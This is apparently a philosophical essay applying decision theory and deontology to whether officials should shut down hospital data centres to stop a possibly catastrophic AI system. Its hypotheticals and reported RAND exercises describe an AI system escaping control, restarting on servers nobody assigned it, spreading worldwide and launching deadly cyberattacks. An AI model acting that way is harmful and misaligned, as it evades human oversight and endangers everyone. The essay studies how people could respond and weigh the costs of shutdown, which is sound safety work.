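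Kosonen shows that if the value of an outcome depends on everyone's total well-being, a bounded theory can rank one prospect above another even though it is better for no one and worse for some. Suppose Alice is the only person affected by a choice between a certain well-being of 10 and a coin toss that gives her either 5 or 16. If the best prospect for Alice is the one with the highest expected well-being, the coin toss is better for her, because it gives her 10.5 on average. But on a bounded scale, extra well-being must eventually count for less, so the rise from 10 to 16 can count for less than the fall from 10 to 5. The theory then ranks the certain 10 above the coin toss, even though it is worse for Alice. Kosonen finds the same kind of conflict when what is best for Alice is itself sensitive to risk.

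A shutdown can produce this conflict on a much larger scale. By Kowalczyk's reasoning, if everyone on Earth were equally likely to be one of the 500 patients, a shutdown when p is 1 in 1,000 would easily improve everyone's chance of living. But with a limit of a million lives, the benefit counts as only 100 lives, so officials would leave the system running. Real patients know that they are in hospital, so a real shutdown would not be better for everyone. That is a reason to worry about how officials treat those patients, but it doesn't explain why 8 billion deaths should count as a million.

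### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends risk-weighted expected utility. Expected utility theory weights each outcome by its probability, but in Buchak's theory the weight also depends on how the outcome ranks among the others. A cautious person can therefore give more weight to the worst case than to an equally likely best case.

For an option with two possible outcomes, the formula is

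worst outcome + r(q) × (best outcome − worst outcome),

where q is the probability of the best outcome and r is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(q) = q, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's standard example of a cautious person uses r(q) = q². A bet that pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails is then worth 0.25 × 100, or 25, instead of 50.

A cautious official may or may not be less willing to sacrifice 500 patients for a small chance of success, depending on whether the official is cautious about how the world turns out or about the difference the shutdown makes.

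Risk aversion can first be applied to the state of the world. If the system keeps running, everyone survives with probability 1 − p, and otherwise nobody does. The risk-weighted value is (1 − p)² × V, which is about (1 − 2p) × V when p is small. A shutdown raises the chance of survival to 1 − 0.9p but kills 500 people, so its risk-weighted value is about (1 − 1.8p) × V − 500. The shutdown is better if 0.2 × p × V exceeds 500. Risk aversion therefore doubles the weight of the catastrophe and halves the break-even probability to 1 in 3.2 million.

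Now measure outcomes by the difference from doing nothing. The shutdown almost always makes things worse by 500 deaths, but it has a probability of 0.1 × p of saving V lives. Its value is about

−500 + (0.1 × p)² × V.

This is positive only if 0.1 × p is above 1 in 4,000, which means that p must be above 1 in 400.

| Rule | Break-even p, V = 8 billion | Break-even p, V = 10^16 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
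| Losses limited to a million lives | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Risk aversion about the state of the world | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 4 trillion |
| Risk aversion about the difference made | 1 in 400 | 1 in 450,000 |

The exact figures depend on setting r(q) = q², which is only an illustration. If r(q) is q³, the difference-making version requires p to be about 1 in 25. Under either version, a large enough V can still justify a shutdown at any nonzero probability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, risk-weighted theory is still fanatical if utility has no limit.

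Philosophers dispute whether weighting risks in this way is rational. Richard Pettigrew objects that it leads to inaccurate valuations. Someone who squares probabilities values a bet on heads and a bet on tails at 25 each, though one will pay 100 and the other nothing. If inaccuracy is the sum of squared errors, valuing both at 50 is more accurate however the coin lands. Buchak replies that inaccurate valuations don't make anyone choose an option that is sure to turn out worse than another.

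In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao treats each choice as part of a series of decisions and argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a policy of always choosing the option with the highest expected value. This is persuasive when the decisions have similar stakes, because good and bad luck then tend to balance out. It is less persuasive for a shutdown, since no number of ordinary decisions could make up for the loss of 8 billion lives.

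### Caring about the world or about one's own difference

Critics of shutdowns need to appeal to risk aversion about the difference one makes, because risk aversion about the state of the world makes a shutdown easier to justify. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) observe in *On the desire to make a difference* that many donors prefer fighting poverty to reducing extinction risk, even when reducing extinction risk would do more good in expectation, and explain this as risk aversion. That explanation likewise works only if they are averse to risk in the difference they personally make.

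Greaves and colleagues argue that such an attitude isn't benevolence, which is a desire for the world to be better. They imagine Jon, who hears of a landslide in a neighbouring town. If it is mild, he can save two people, and one will die. If it is severe, he can save six, and 14 will die. Jon hopes it is severe, because he would then save more lives.

Jon can't make the landslide worse, so his preference is harmless. Under uncertainty, though, caring about the difference one makes can lead to worse choices. Suppose a coin toss will affect how many people survive an accident. If officials do nothing, ten people survive on heads and none on tails. If they intervene, one survives on heads and 11 on tails. Intervening is clearly better, since equal chances of one or 11 survivors beat equal chances of none or ten. But compared with doing nothing, intervening means either nine fewer survivors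 or 11 more. With r(q) = q², officials who care about the difference they make value that gamble at −9 + 0.25 × 20, or −4, so they do nothing.

These officials violate stochastic dominance, because intervening is at least as likely as not intervening to leave at least any given number of survivors, and more likely for some numbers. Greaves and colleagues show that risk aversion about the difference one makes conflicts with this principle in general.

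They also show that this kind of risk aversion can be collectively self-defeating. Suppose 1,000 officials each face an independent incident with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if they don't order a shutdown. Each shutdown would kill 500 patients and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Squaring that chance makes the shutdown worth only 80 lives, so every official refuses. If they all ordered shutdowns, 500,000 patients would die, but humanity's chance of survival would rise from about 37 to 41 per cent, which is worth about 310 million lives in expectation. Even if we square the group's chance of making the difference, the shutdowns are worth about 12 million lives.

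The attitude also requires a fixed definition of doing nothing. Suppose a standing order closes the data centre automatically unless an official intervenes. Keeping it open now counts as the action, which usually saves 500 patients but has a small chance of losing everyone. With the same caution, the official should keep it open only if p is below 1 in 3.2 million. Changing the default has moved the break-even probability by a factor of 8,000, although the patients, the AI system and the evidence are the same.

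Greaves and colleagues discuss whether caring about the difference one makes oneself might be part of wanting a meaningful life, and they do not say it is always wrong. Officials have a better reason to care about their own actions, since a shutdown would make them responsible for killing patients. But that is an objection to killing, and squaring the probability of success is a poor way to express it, because doing so would equally discourage an official from spending money on a rescue that would probably fail.

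### Choosing anything that is not dominated

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposes that an option is rationally permissible unless some alternative stochastically dominates it. Nearly every decision theorist accepts that we should avoid dominated options, so the theory starts from a more widely accepted premise than the expected-value rule does.

At first the theory looks much too permissive. Suppose officials can choose between a 51 per cent chance of saving ten people and a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000. Neither option dominates the other, because the first is more likely to save at least ten people but only the second could save 1,000. The theory so far therefore allows officials to choose the first, which seems absurd.

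Tarsney answers that officials who care about the total value in the world are also uncertain about everything their choice doesn't affect. As in the Egyptian village example, this background uncertainty can make one option dominate another, but here that doesn't require a coincidence.

Suppose a gamble is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death, and the alternative is to do nothing. The total value of the outcome also depends on background value, which the choice doesn't affect. For any given total, the gamble brings the world up to it if the background value falls short by up to two lives and the gamble succeeds. It keeps the world below that total if the background value would have reached it with less than one life to spare and the gamble fails. The first range of background values is twice as wide as the second. If the background is uncertain enough that neighbouring values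 are almost equally likely, the gamble therefore raises the chance of reaching every total, so it stochastically dominates doing nothing.

This requires the background probabilities to fall off fairly slowly at the extremes, at most exponentially, but the uncertainty need not be large. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent is 95 per cent sure that the background total is within 500 lives of their estimate. An option has a 50 per cent chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two people. Its expected value is positive if the chance of saving them is above 25 per cent, and it stochastically dominates doing nothing if that chance is above 25.2 per cent. For ordinary choices like this, the two rules almost coincide.

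The thresholds for positive expected value and stochastic dominance differ when the chance of success is small and the prize is large. If the same option could save 2,000 people instead of two, its expected value would be positive when the chance of success is above 0.025 per cent, but it would dominate only above about 0.3 per cent, 12 times higher. Between those figures, accepting the gamble is rational but not compulsory.

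### How small is small enough

For a choice between saving one life for certain and a tiny chance of saving an enormous number, Tarsney calculates that the threshold is roughly one divided by the width of the background uncertainty. This width is the size of the range, in lives, that has a 50 per cent chance of containing the true total. Once the number of lives that might be saved is much larger than that width, increasing it further hardly changes the threshold. If the certain loss is 500 lives instead of one, the threshold is about 500 times higher.

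Tarsney thinks it is safe to assume a width of at least a billion lives. In the running example, a shutdown is then required on these grounds when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 2 million, so p must be above roughly 1 in 200,000. This threshold is about the same whether V is 8 billion or 10^16. If p is 1 in 2 trillion, officials are permitted to refuse the shutdown.

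But a billion lives is a cautious figure, and a larger one makes many more shutdowns compulsory. Tarsney notes that the observable universe contains at least 200 billion galaxies, and that nobody knows how much lies beyond it. An uncertainty of 10^16 lives in the total averages only 50,000 lives per galaxy. That much uncertainty lowers the threshold for p to about 1 in 2 trillion. A shutdown at that probability could be compulsory if V were far above 10^16, such as Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24.

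Tarsney would not see this as a refutation. If a gamble that seems Pascalian turns out to dominate its alternative, we have found a better argument for taking it than we had before.

Tarsney uses a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being in his universe, to defend the strange idea that life in distant galaxies should help decide whether a hospital keeps its computers. Methuselah can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10 per cent chance of 1,500, and either choice seems reasonable. Suppose a box will later give him a random number of happy or unhappy years, usually in the thousands. Choosing the certain 100 years then no longer guarantees him 100 good years overall, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching any total he might care about. If he cares only about his total, he no longer has a reason to choose the certain 100 years.

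The story is convincing for Methuselah because all the years are his. Officials may reasonably think they are responsible for people on Earth, not for the total happiness in the universe. Their background uncertainty would then be much narrower. If their uncertainty about how many people other disasters will kill were 5 million lives, the threshold for p would be about 1 in 1,000. Tarsney's result also requires the background uncertainty to be independent of the gamble. If officials suspect that AI systems destroy most civilisations that build them, bad news about this AI system is also bad news about distant planets, and the result no longer applies directly.

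For officials who care about total value, the result undermines the higher break-even probabilities of 1 in 200 and 1 in 400. At a p of 1 in 1,000, someone who counts any loss above a million lives as a million, or who squares the chance of making a difference, would leave the system running. But with a background uncertainty of a billion lives, shutting it down stochastically dominates leaving it running, because it gives the world a better chance of reaching any given level of total value.

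When p is below Tarsney's threshold, the theory permits officials to spare the patients, but it also permits the shutdown, which makes the worst outcomes slightly less likely. An official can rationally either refuse or agree to sacrifice 500 people for a one in a trillion chance. Any reason to forbid the shutdown must therefore come from something other than stochastic dominance.

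## False alarms, extortion and shutdowns that backfire

If a government closed data centres whenever the expected-value rule favoured doing so, we could judge that policy by the results of applying it repeatedly. At the break-even point of the running example, p is 1 in 1.6 million and each shutdown lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 16 million, so preventing one catastrophe takes 16 million shutdowns on average. At 500 deaths each, those shutdowns would kill 8 billion people, as many as the catastrophe would.

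Nearly all of these shutdowns are false alarms, meaning they respond to threats that would not have caused a catastrophe. On average, only ten of the 16 million incidents would end in catastrophe without a shutdown, and nine of those ten would do so even with one, because a shutdown removes just a tenth of the risk. At one a day, the shutdowns would take about 44,000 years. A century of daily shutdowns would kill 18 million patients and have about a 1 in 440 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

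### The long run

The long-run argument for expected value relies on luck averaging out over many repetitions, but the world could never go through enough shutdowns for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also objects that the argument requires the repetitions to be independent, so that one result doesn't change the chances or the value of the next. It adds that even a very long series makes a good average only highly probable.

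The outcomes of shutdown decisions are far from independent, because extinction ends the series of incidents. If humanity faced 16 million unrelated incidents, each with a p of 1 in 1.6 million, its chance of surviving them all would be about 1 in 22,000 without shutdowns and 1 in 8,100 with them. Shutdowns would nearly triple the chance of survival, but officials can't defend the policy by promising a good average result, since humanity would almost certainly die out before the series ended.

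*Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* points out that someone who maximises expected utility may be practically certain to end up with nothing in the long run. This can happen even with money, for example if a coin toss triples your stake on heads and loses all of it on tails. Betting everything on one toss raises your expected wealth by half, but if you do this 20 times in a row, you have less than one chance in a million of having any money left.

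Repeating a gamble doesn't always make it acceptable. The economist Paul Samuelson proved in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) that if an expected-utility maximiser would refuse a particular favourable bet however much they had already won or lost, they can't rationally accept a long series of such bets. The proof doesn't apply to many cautious people, whose willingness to take the bet depends on how much they have already won or lost, and who would accept 100 such bets but refuse a single one.

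### A lifetime of decisions

Zhao agrees that the simple long-run argument fails and tries to repair it. In one example, an official can choose a response to an outbreak that has a 50 per cent chance of saving all 1,000 infected people, or one that is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the second, but over 100 such outbreaks, always choosing the first has a 97.2 per cent chance of saving more people.

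Zhao's argument covers a lifetime of different decisions, not just the same outbreak faced 100 times, as long as the outcomes are independent. Zhao argues that nearly everyone should prefer to maximise expected value over such a series, then appeals to resolute choice, the principle that we should pick the best long-term plan and stick to it even when a particular decision looks too risky on its own. Zhao similarly argues that if everyone in a group would be better off with a rule of maximising expected value, no official has a special excuse for breaking it.

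This defence doesn't extend to the shutdown, because Zhao concedes that it can fail when one decision has higher stakes than all the others combined. If an official made 10,000 other decisions with ten lives at stake in each, those decisions would involve 100,000 lives, and a catastrophe that kills everyone would involve 80,000 times as many. Zhao also sets aside choices that violate moral constraints, including constraints on actively exposing people to harm, which a shutdown may well violate.

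The series may have to be very long. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101. For someone whose utility rises with the logarithm of the number of people cured, the gamble becomes the better policy only if they will face the choice at least 5,060 times. Suppose an official takes the same attitude to the lives a shutdown saves, and each shutdown has a 1 in 16 million chance of success and saves 1 per cent more people in expectation than it kills. Shutting down would become the better policy only over about 800 million shutdowns, which would kill 400 billion patients.

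Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism elsewhere, adds that after any finite series of ordinary decisions, a moderately cautious person can still reasonably disagree with the expected-value rule about one further decision if its stakes are high enough. A political leader deciding whether to start a war may be in this position. Agreement between the two approaches about everyday choices would be little comfort, because we most need to get the rare decisions with enormous stakes right.

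### Inviting false threats

A standing rule also changes how other people behave. If a government announced that it would close data centres at a 1 in 1.6 million chance of catastrophe, anyone who could get officials to give a false report those odds could cause a shutdown. Many more people could do this than the few who could convince an expert that humanity is probably about to die. Such a person might demand money for keeping quiet, or make the report to take a rival's services offline.

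Suppose officials receive ten genuine alarms a year, each with a p of 1 in 1 million, which is high enough to justify a shutdown. If they also receive six false alarms that they can't tell from the genuine ones, the average p falls to the break-even point of 1 in 1.6 million. A seventh false alarm pushes the average below that point, so officials who allow for false alarms should leave all 17 systems running, including the ten whose shutdown would have been justified.

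If V counts only people alive today, officials eventually stop ordering shutdowns after many false reports, even when a threat is genuine. If V is 10^16, the break-even p is so low that officials would keep ordering shutdowns until there were 20 million alarms. Those shutdowns would kill 10 billion patients, more people than are alive today.

When a report comes with a demand, officials have another reason to doubt it. Hiller and Hasan argue that someone with vast magical powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so the mugger's request is evidence that he has no such powers. If people who really control a world-ending AI system are a tenth as likely to ask for money as bluffers are, a demand for money lowers the probability that the threat is real from one in a million to about one in 10 million. But governments and armed groups do make demands backed by real weapons.

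Someone who would accept the expected-value rule for a single secret decision therefore has a reason to want a stricter rule as public policy. If the threshold is 1 in 100, a faker needs much better evidence, and officials can insist on evidence from several independent sources. But they will also ignore some genuine threats. Ignoring an alarm with a p of 1 in 1,000 loses 800,000 lives in expectation, before subtracting the 500 patients. Officials can reduce this expected loss by answering doubtful alarms with less drastic measures, as Gruetzemacher recommends.

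### Attribution in the RAND exercises

Even when an attack is real, officials may not know who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran with a total of 50 participants, including seven current or former senior US officials. The participants played members of a committee advising the president. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government didn't know who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

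Before they knew this, the participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, so a wrong guess could turn the United States against China, whose help it needed most.

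The participants also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. One was to isolate data centres that the attack might have compromised. But if hospitals depend on those data centres, isolating them could kill patients, and officials might well regret it. The participants recognised that emergency measures would have side effects and asked for better estimates of them. They also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive.

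The exercises involved small groups discussing a scripted crisis in which the AI threat turned out to be real, so we can't use them to estimate how often real officials would blame the wrong culprit. They do suggest that officials need to know more than that something terrible might happen before they can decide how to respond.

### Many muggers

So far, the calculation has counted the patients a shutdown kills but not the chance that the shutdown itself leads to a catastrophe. Hiller and Hasan accuse Pascal's mugger of a similar omission. In their version of the story, a stranger interrupts the robbery to ask what might happen if Pascal refuses. Another mugger in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for keeping his wallet. This is absurdly unlikely, but so is the original offer, and Pascal has no reason to think either is more likely.

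The "many muggers" reply is that the mugger makes Pascal think about remote possibilities on one side of the choice and overlook similar ones on the other. Once Pascal considers both, only the difference between them matters. Unlike a probability floor, this reply doesn't allow him to ignore a risk just because it is small. For example, Hiller and Hasan think that people shouldn't go for frivolous drives. The emissions might do a little harm or a little good, but harm is more likely, so the two possibilities don't cancel.

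*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the simple case for an off switch assumes people can stop the dangerous activity without creating an even greater hazard. Vermeer (2025) explains how that assumption could fail in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study. Vermeer considers three drastic responses to an AI system that has spread around the world, and doubts that any would work reliably.

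The response could do more damage to human defences than to the AI system. If the system could recover from backups, people would have crippled the computers, communications and power supplies they needed to fight it. The most extreme response in the study, which would use nuclear explosions in space to disable electronics, could also start a nuclear war if other nuclear powers mistook it for a first strike and retaliated.

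Closing a data centre wouldn't look like a nuclear attack. Vermeer leaves such local measures out of the study and thinks they would probably be better when officials can identify specific targets. But even a local shutdown could weaken human defences. In every RAND exercise, some participants thought defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would require AI too, and a shutdown might disable the data centres that the defensive AI runs on.

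Suppose a shutdown stops the AI system one time in five. When it fails, people have to fight the system without the computers they turned off. If this makes catastrophe a quarter more likely in those cases, the overall risk is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 times its original level, so the shutdown removes no risk and e is zero. If losing the computers raises the risk by more than a quarter, e is negative and the shutdown makes catastrophe more likely overall.

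### Risk removed minus risk added

A shutdown could also cause an entirely different catastrophe, such as a war. Let a be the probability that it causes one that would not otherwise have happened. The difference made is then p × e − a, the risk removed minus the risk added. If both catastrophes would kill V people, the rule is to shut down if

(p × e − a) × V > D.

When p is one in a million, the shutdown in the running example saves 800 lives in expectation and kills 500 people. An added risk of only 1 in 25 million would mean 320 more deaths in expectation. That would reduce the benefit to 480 lives, fewer than the 500 the shutdown kills, so officials should leave the system running.

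| Risk added by the shutdown (a) | Break-even p, V = 8 billion | Break-even p, V = 10^16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 615,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If a shutdown itself adds a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction, that hardly matters when V includes only people alive today, but it raises the break-even probability 20,000-fold when V is 10^16. A larger V increases the expected harm from the added risk as well as the expected benefit of the shutdown, so officials can no longer justify a shutdown just by choosing a larger V. To justify closing the data centre when p is one in a trillion, they would have to be confident that closing it adds less than 1 in 20 trillion to the risk of extinction.

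Supporters of a shutdown can fairly reply that the catastrophes it might cause are usually less bad than extinction. If only the present population counts, a war that killed a billion people would be an eighth as bad as extinction. If V is 10^16 and humanity recovered, the war would be a ten-millionth as bad. The table therefore applies in full only where a shutdown adds to the risk of extinction.

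Some of these risks are more mundane than nuclear war. If a shutdown killed 500 patients and the alarm proved false, officials might hesitate the next time. Suppose the next incident has a p of 1 in 1,000, and officials are one percentage point less likely to order a shutdown because of the first one. The first shutdown would then have added 1 in 100,000 to the risk of extinction, ten times what it removed if its own p was one in a million. On the other hand, the first shutdown might lead hospitals to keep paper records, so that the next one would kill fewer patients and officials would be more willing to order it. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

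### When opposing chances cancel

Even if unknown effects like these nearly cancel out, the difference can be large. If V is 10^16 lives and a shutdown removes a risk of 1 in 10 million but adds another 99 per cent as large, the shutdown still saves 10 million lives in expectation.

Hiller and Hasan claim that Pascal, with the evidence he has, can't reasonably expect more from one side than from the other. They don't claim that the opposing chances are exactly equal in reality. They compare the mugger's offer to the possibility that Pascal's wallet will grow wings and land in a sink. As far as Pascal can tell, the wallet is as likely to fly into the mugger's sink if he gives it away as into his own sink if he keeps it.

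Officials considering a shutdown have better evidence than that. They know that an AI system keeps restarting on servers nobody assigned to it, and turning off those servers would directly interfere with it. A shutdown might lead to extinction, but mostly in less direct ways that depend on how other people react. If officials have good reason to think a shutdown removes more risk than it adds, the many-muggers reply gives them no reason to ignore the difference.

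Opponents also can't make the danger disappear by dividing it into many tiny risks. When Pascal worries about getting knocked out, Hiller and Hasan's mugger suggests that he ignore every instant at which the blow might come, because the chance at each one is negligible. But stepping back makes a blow less likely at every instant, and nothing offsets those reductions. Similarly, if a shutdown makes each of twenty routes to extinction slightly less likely, officials should count all twenty reductions.

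The reply is more convincing for everyday choices. Hiller and Hasan reject Balfour's conclusion that we should make even minor decisions for the sake of the far future, because they think at least some of the tiny risks he describes have equally likely counterparts. Someone choosing between two routes to a grocery shop has no idea which is more likely to save humanity, so they can choose based on traffic.

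Whether a shutdown is more like the grocery trip or the mugger's fist depends largely on p. If p is 1 in 100, the shutdown removes a risk of 1 in 1,000, and closing a few data centres seems unlikely to add that much. If p is one in a trillion, the shutdown removes a risk of only 1 in 10 trillion, and nobody can say whether it would add more than that. If officials lack evidence and treat the added and removed risks as equal, the shutdown would certainly cause 500 deaths and have no expected benefit, so they should keep the system running. To justify a shutdown, they would need evidence that it lowers the overall risk of extinction, and a higher estimate of the number of future people is not such evidence.

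## Causing some deaths to reduce a risk to everyone

Even if officials have good evidence that closing a data centre would lower the overall risk of extinction, and that it would save more lives in expectation than it ends, they might have no right to close it. Almost everyone would call it murder if a surgeon killed one healthy person and used the organs to save five others.

Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* uses a case like this to distinguish two kinds of moral theory. Consequentialists think an act is permissible only if no alternative has a better outcome. Deontologists think it can be wrong to bring about the best outcome, partly because our duties not to harm people are stricter than our duties to help them. A consequentialist who counts every life equally can largely rely on the expected-value rule, but a deontologist must also consider what officials do to patients when they switch off a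 hospital's computers.

### Killing, withdrawing help and side effects

Philosophers distinguish doing harm, such as pushing someone into a river, from allowing it, such as failing to pull them out. Disabling a hospital's systems can look like either. We usually say that a doctor who switches off a ventilator at the patient's request lets the patient die, but that an intruder who flips the same switch kills the patient. The difference seems to depend on who was providing the help and whether they had the right to stop.

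By that standard, most emergency shutdowns do harm. A charity that lent a hospital free computing could perhaps withdraw it and claim only to have stopped helping. A cloud company has a weaker claim, because it promised the service and is paid for it. A government that orders the company to close has the weakest claim, because it cuts off help that someone else was willing to keep giving. This puts its officials in much the same position as the intruder, though their motive is far better.

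Leaving the AI system running usually only allows harm. But if the government built or runs the system, officials who leave it on may be responsible for killing anyone it kills. They would then be choosing between two ways of causing deaths, and the distinction between causing and allowing harm would no longer favour the patients so clearly.

Another distinction is between harm that someone intends and harm that they merely foresee. The surgeon needs the victim's organs, whereas the shutdown would stop the AI system just as well if hospitals kept every patient alive using paper records. The patients' deaths are a foreseen side effect, which many deontologists find easier to justify than an intended killing.

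Lazar gives three examples with runaway trolleys. In the first, a trolley is heading for ten people, and you may divert it onto a track where it will kill two. In the second, separate trolleys threaten your son and ten strangers. You can stop only one, and you may save your son. In the third, you can save your son only by diverting a trolley onto two strangers, which you may not do. So a parent may let ten people die to save their child but may not kill two to do so, even though saving ten people can justify killing two.

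Lazar concludes that a reason can be strong enough to justify an act but not to require it. Officials could therefore be permitted, but not obligated, to order a shutdown.

The shutdown resembles diverting a trolley onto 500 people, except that Lazar's trolley will certainly kill the ten people if nobody diverts it. In the shutdown case, when p is one in a million, the main track is almost certainly empty, and even if it isn't, diverting the trolley would remove only a tenth of the danger. We can't use our intuitions about ordinary trolleys to decide whether we may kill 500 people for a 1 in 10 million chance of saving everyone else.

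### How much has to be at stake

Threshold deontologists hold that killing is wrong unless enough is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a theory that allows killing an innocent person only if this saves at least 1,000 others, and suggests modelling the theory by counting a killing as 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die.

On this theory, officials may kill 500 patients only if doing so saves at least 500,000 people. It is unclear what counts as saving them. If it is enough that an AI system might kill all 8 billion people, then anyone could lift the constraint by describing a remote possibility of extinction, and there would be little point in having it.

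Officials deciding whether to shut down an AI system need to know what is subjectively permissible, given their imperfect information. What Lazar calls objective permissibility depends on all the relevant facts, including whether the system really would have killed everyone and whether the shutdown would have stopped it.

The obvious compromise is to multiply the stakes by the probability. The shutdown then has to save 500,000 lives in expectation, so in the running example p must be above 1 in 1,600, a thousand times the ordinary break-even probability. But if we count future generations and set V at 10^16, the required probability falls to 1 in 2 billion. That is a reduction by a factor of more than a million, which more than cancels the thousandfold protection for the patients.

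Officials could separately require a minimum likelihood, such as a p of at least 1 in 100, as well as enough lives at stake. A larger V could not compensate for a p below that minimum, but the requirement would be a probability floor and would have all the difficulties of choosing and applying one.

### Absolute prohibitions and uncertain killings

Moral absolutists think that no benefit can justify killing an innocent person. A shutdown of this size is practically certain to kill someone, so it seems easy for them to conclude that officials must not order it, even if p is 90 per cent. But absolutists also need a view about smaller measures that probably won't kill anyone. It would be absurd to forbid officials to disconnect one server because of a one in a billion chance that a patient will die.

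Treating a killing as infinitely bad doesn't work, because even a one in a billion chance of killing someone would then be infinitely bad. Disconnecting the server would be as bad as certain murder. Always choosing the option with the smallest chance of killing doesn't work either. Barrington quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan's complaint that people who did this would "have to stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move".

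An absolutist might refuse to compare killing with anything else. Lazar argues that this would make every decision impossible, because nearly everything we do carries a small chance of killing someone. If we could compare a small chance of killing with some benefit, we could increase the chance step by step until we were comparing the benefit with a certain killing. So if a certain killing can't be compared with anything, a small chance of killing can't be either.

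The natural solution is to forbid an act only when its probability of killing an innocent person is above some limit. Smith and Jackson (2006) raised a problem for this solution in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the problem with their example of two skiers. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and you can stop each one only by shooting them. You believe that you may kill a murderer to protect others, but may never kill someone who endangers them by accident. You can't tell whether the skiers know that they are endangering people.

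Suppose you may shoot as long as the chance of killing an innocent person is below 10 per cent, and each of two skiers has an independent 8 per cent chance of being innocent. You may then shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is about 15 per cent, so you may not shoot both. Judging each shot separately would allow both shots, but it would still forbid firing a single bullet that would kill both skiers, and it is hard to believe that you may kill them with two bullets but not with one.

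Officials could easily face the same problem. Suppose they want to disconnect 100 servers, each of which supports a different patient, and disconnecting any one of them has a 0.5 per cent chance of killing that patient. If the limit for a single act is a 1 per cent chance of killing someone, they are allowed to disconnect all the servers one at a time. But they are not allowed to press a button that disconnects them all at once, because pressing it has about a 39 per cent chance of killing at least one patient.

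Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied that the limit should apply to each possible victim separately. Officials could then press the button, because no patient faces more than a 0.5 per cent risk. Michael Huemer objected that the problem returns when several acts endanger the same person. He also pointed out that this rule, like a probability floor applied person by person, favours spreading a risk across many people even if more of them die. With a limit of 2 per cent, officials could order a shutdown that killed 500 of 50,000 inpatients, but could not expose a single patient to a 3 per cent risk.

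### Filtering and weighing

Barrington tries to rescue absolutism with a theory called Filtered Maximization. Under it, officials first give each outcome a "duty value", which is more negative the more seriously they violate their duties in that outcome. They then rule out any option whose expected duty value is below a threshold, and choose the remaining option with the highest expected value.

If a killing has a duty value of −10 million and the threshold is −1,000, an act may carry up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person, or a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing two. Officials can therefore take small risks, but the permitted chance falls as the number of people who could die rises. An option that fails this first step is ruled out, however large its ordinary benefits.

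A shutdown that kills 500 patients has an expected duty value of −5 billion, which is far too low to pass the first step. Officials never reach the second step, so the number of future people they count makes no difference. This blocks the Pascalian argument, but it also forbids the shutdown when extinction is otherwise certain and the shutdown would certainly prevent it.

Barrington allows duties of equal rank to be traded against each other. Suppose saving lives ranks equally with not killing, each life saved has a duty value of 1 million, and each killing counts 10 million against an act. The shutdown then passes if it saves about ten people in expectation for each patient it kills. In the running example, that requires p to be above 1 in 160,000. With a V of 10^16, p need only be above 1 in 200 billion, so a tiny probability can again justify the shutdown, as in the Pascalian argument.

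| Weight of the constraint | Lowest p, V = 8 billion | Lowest p, V = 10^16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (expected-value rule) | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| One killing outweighs saving ten lives | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 200 billion |
| One killing outweighs saving 1,000 lives | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 2 billion |
| Not killing always comes first | Never permitted | Never permitted |

So the result depends on how the duties rank, which Barrington leaves to other moral arguments. He also leaves open what to do when every option fails the first step. That could happen if a government runs the dangerous AI system itself, since leaving it on might also violate the duty not to kill.

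The filter can also make a decision depend on a danger that both options share. In an example adapted from Barrington, a killing has a duty value of −100 and the threshold is −5. Under either of two plans, there is a 2 per cent chance that a faulty generator will kill a patient. Plan B has a further 4 per cent chance of killing a patient, in circumstances where thousands of people would lose their homes under plan A. Plan B's total risk is 6 per cent, which gives it an expected duty value of −6, so it fails and officials choose plan A. Without the generator risk, plan B's value would be −4 and it would pass.

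Then an engineer reports that the generator is fine. Plan B's risk falls to about 4 per cent, so the plan passes, and officials should switch to it if losing thousands of homes outweighs a death. Yet the generator posed the same risk under both plans, so it is strange that learning it is fine should change which plan is better.

Lazar thinks deontologists don't need a filter. They should weigh each reason in proportion to its probability, as expected utility theory does, but give more weight to the reason not to kill. Lazar also thinks killing an innocent person is worse if the killer thought beforehand that the victim was probably innocent, because taking a greater risk of wronging someone shows them less respect. Officials know that the patients are innocent and that some of them will almost certainly die, so the reason not to kill them should count heavily against a shutdown.

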